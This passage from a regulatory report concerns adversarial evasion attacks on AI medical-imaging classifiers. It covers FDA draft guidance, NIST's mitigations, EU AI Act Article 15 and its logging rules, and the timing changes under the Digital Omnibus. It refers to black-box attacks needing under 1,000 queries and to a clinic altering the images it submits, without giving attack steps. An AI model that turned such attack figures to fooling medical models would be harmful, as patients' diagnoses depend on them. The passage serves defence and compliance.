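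To counter evasion, the draft suggests strict input checks and adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on adversarial images with their correct labels. It warns that this training can make the model less accurate. It mentions cryptographic hashes only as a way to protect training data from tampering, not a patient's scan. The cybersecurity section sets no query limit.

The draft was not yet final in October 2026. According to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, the agency made finishing it a priority for the fiscal year that had just begun. Its priorities also include a first draft of guidance on generative AI, which would matter for the vision-language models. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risks and monitor them after release.

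Manufacturers can also use AAMI CR515:2025, a more specialised document from a US association for medical technology. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes it as a detailed guide to threat modelling, which means listing how someone might attack a system before deciding how to protect it. The guide covers 15 types of threat to medical machine learning. A threat model for the reading service would have to include the staff who can upload images as well as intruders.

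NIST says that recent black-box attacks usually need fewer than 1,000 queries, which is ten days' allowance on one account at 100 a day. For evasion, it singles out three kinds of mitigation:

- adversarial training;
- randomised smoothing, which takes the most common prediction over many noisy copies of the input;
- formal verification, which proves mathematically that no change within a given bound alters the result.

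All three aim to make the model harder to fool, however many queries the attacker makes, and query limits are not among them. NIST warns that each reduces accuracy or requires more computation. Formal verification also does not yet scale well to large networks.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an independent assessment before sale, as most diagnostic imaging software does. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, manufacturers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. The article leaves the choice of measures open and does not mention query limits.

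The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits an intruder in the reading service better than a clinic that alters images it is entitled to submit. The requirement to deal with adversarial examples is not limited to unauthorised parties, so a manufacturer would be unwise to ignore the clinic. Other articles require high-risk systems to log events automatically and generally require users such as hospitals to keep the logs for at least six months. Six months of logs is enough to reconstruct a 500-query search made at 100 queries a day, but not a search that lasts for years.

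None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus amendments, which were in force by late July 2026 according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate. The later date covers medical devices. EU medical device law already requires manufacturers to specify security measures for their software, including protection against unauthorised access.

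The requirements could still change before 2028. According to a legal note on Mondaq about the provisional agreement, machinery is exempt from direct application of the Act but medical devices are not, so device manufacturers will probably have to follow both the Act and the medical device rules. Where the two overlap, the European Commission can limit some of the Act's requirements through further legislation (Cuatrecasas, *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*). Before the amendments passed, DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape* described a separate proposal, then still under negotiation, to remove AI medical devices from the high-risk rules altogether.
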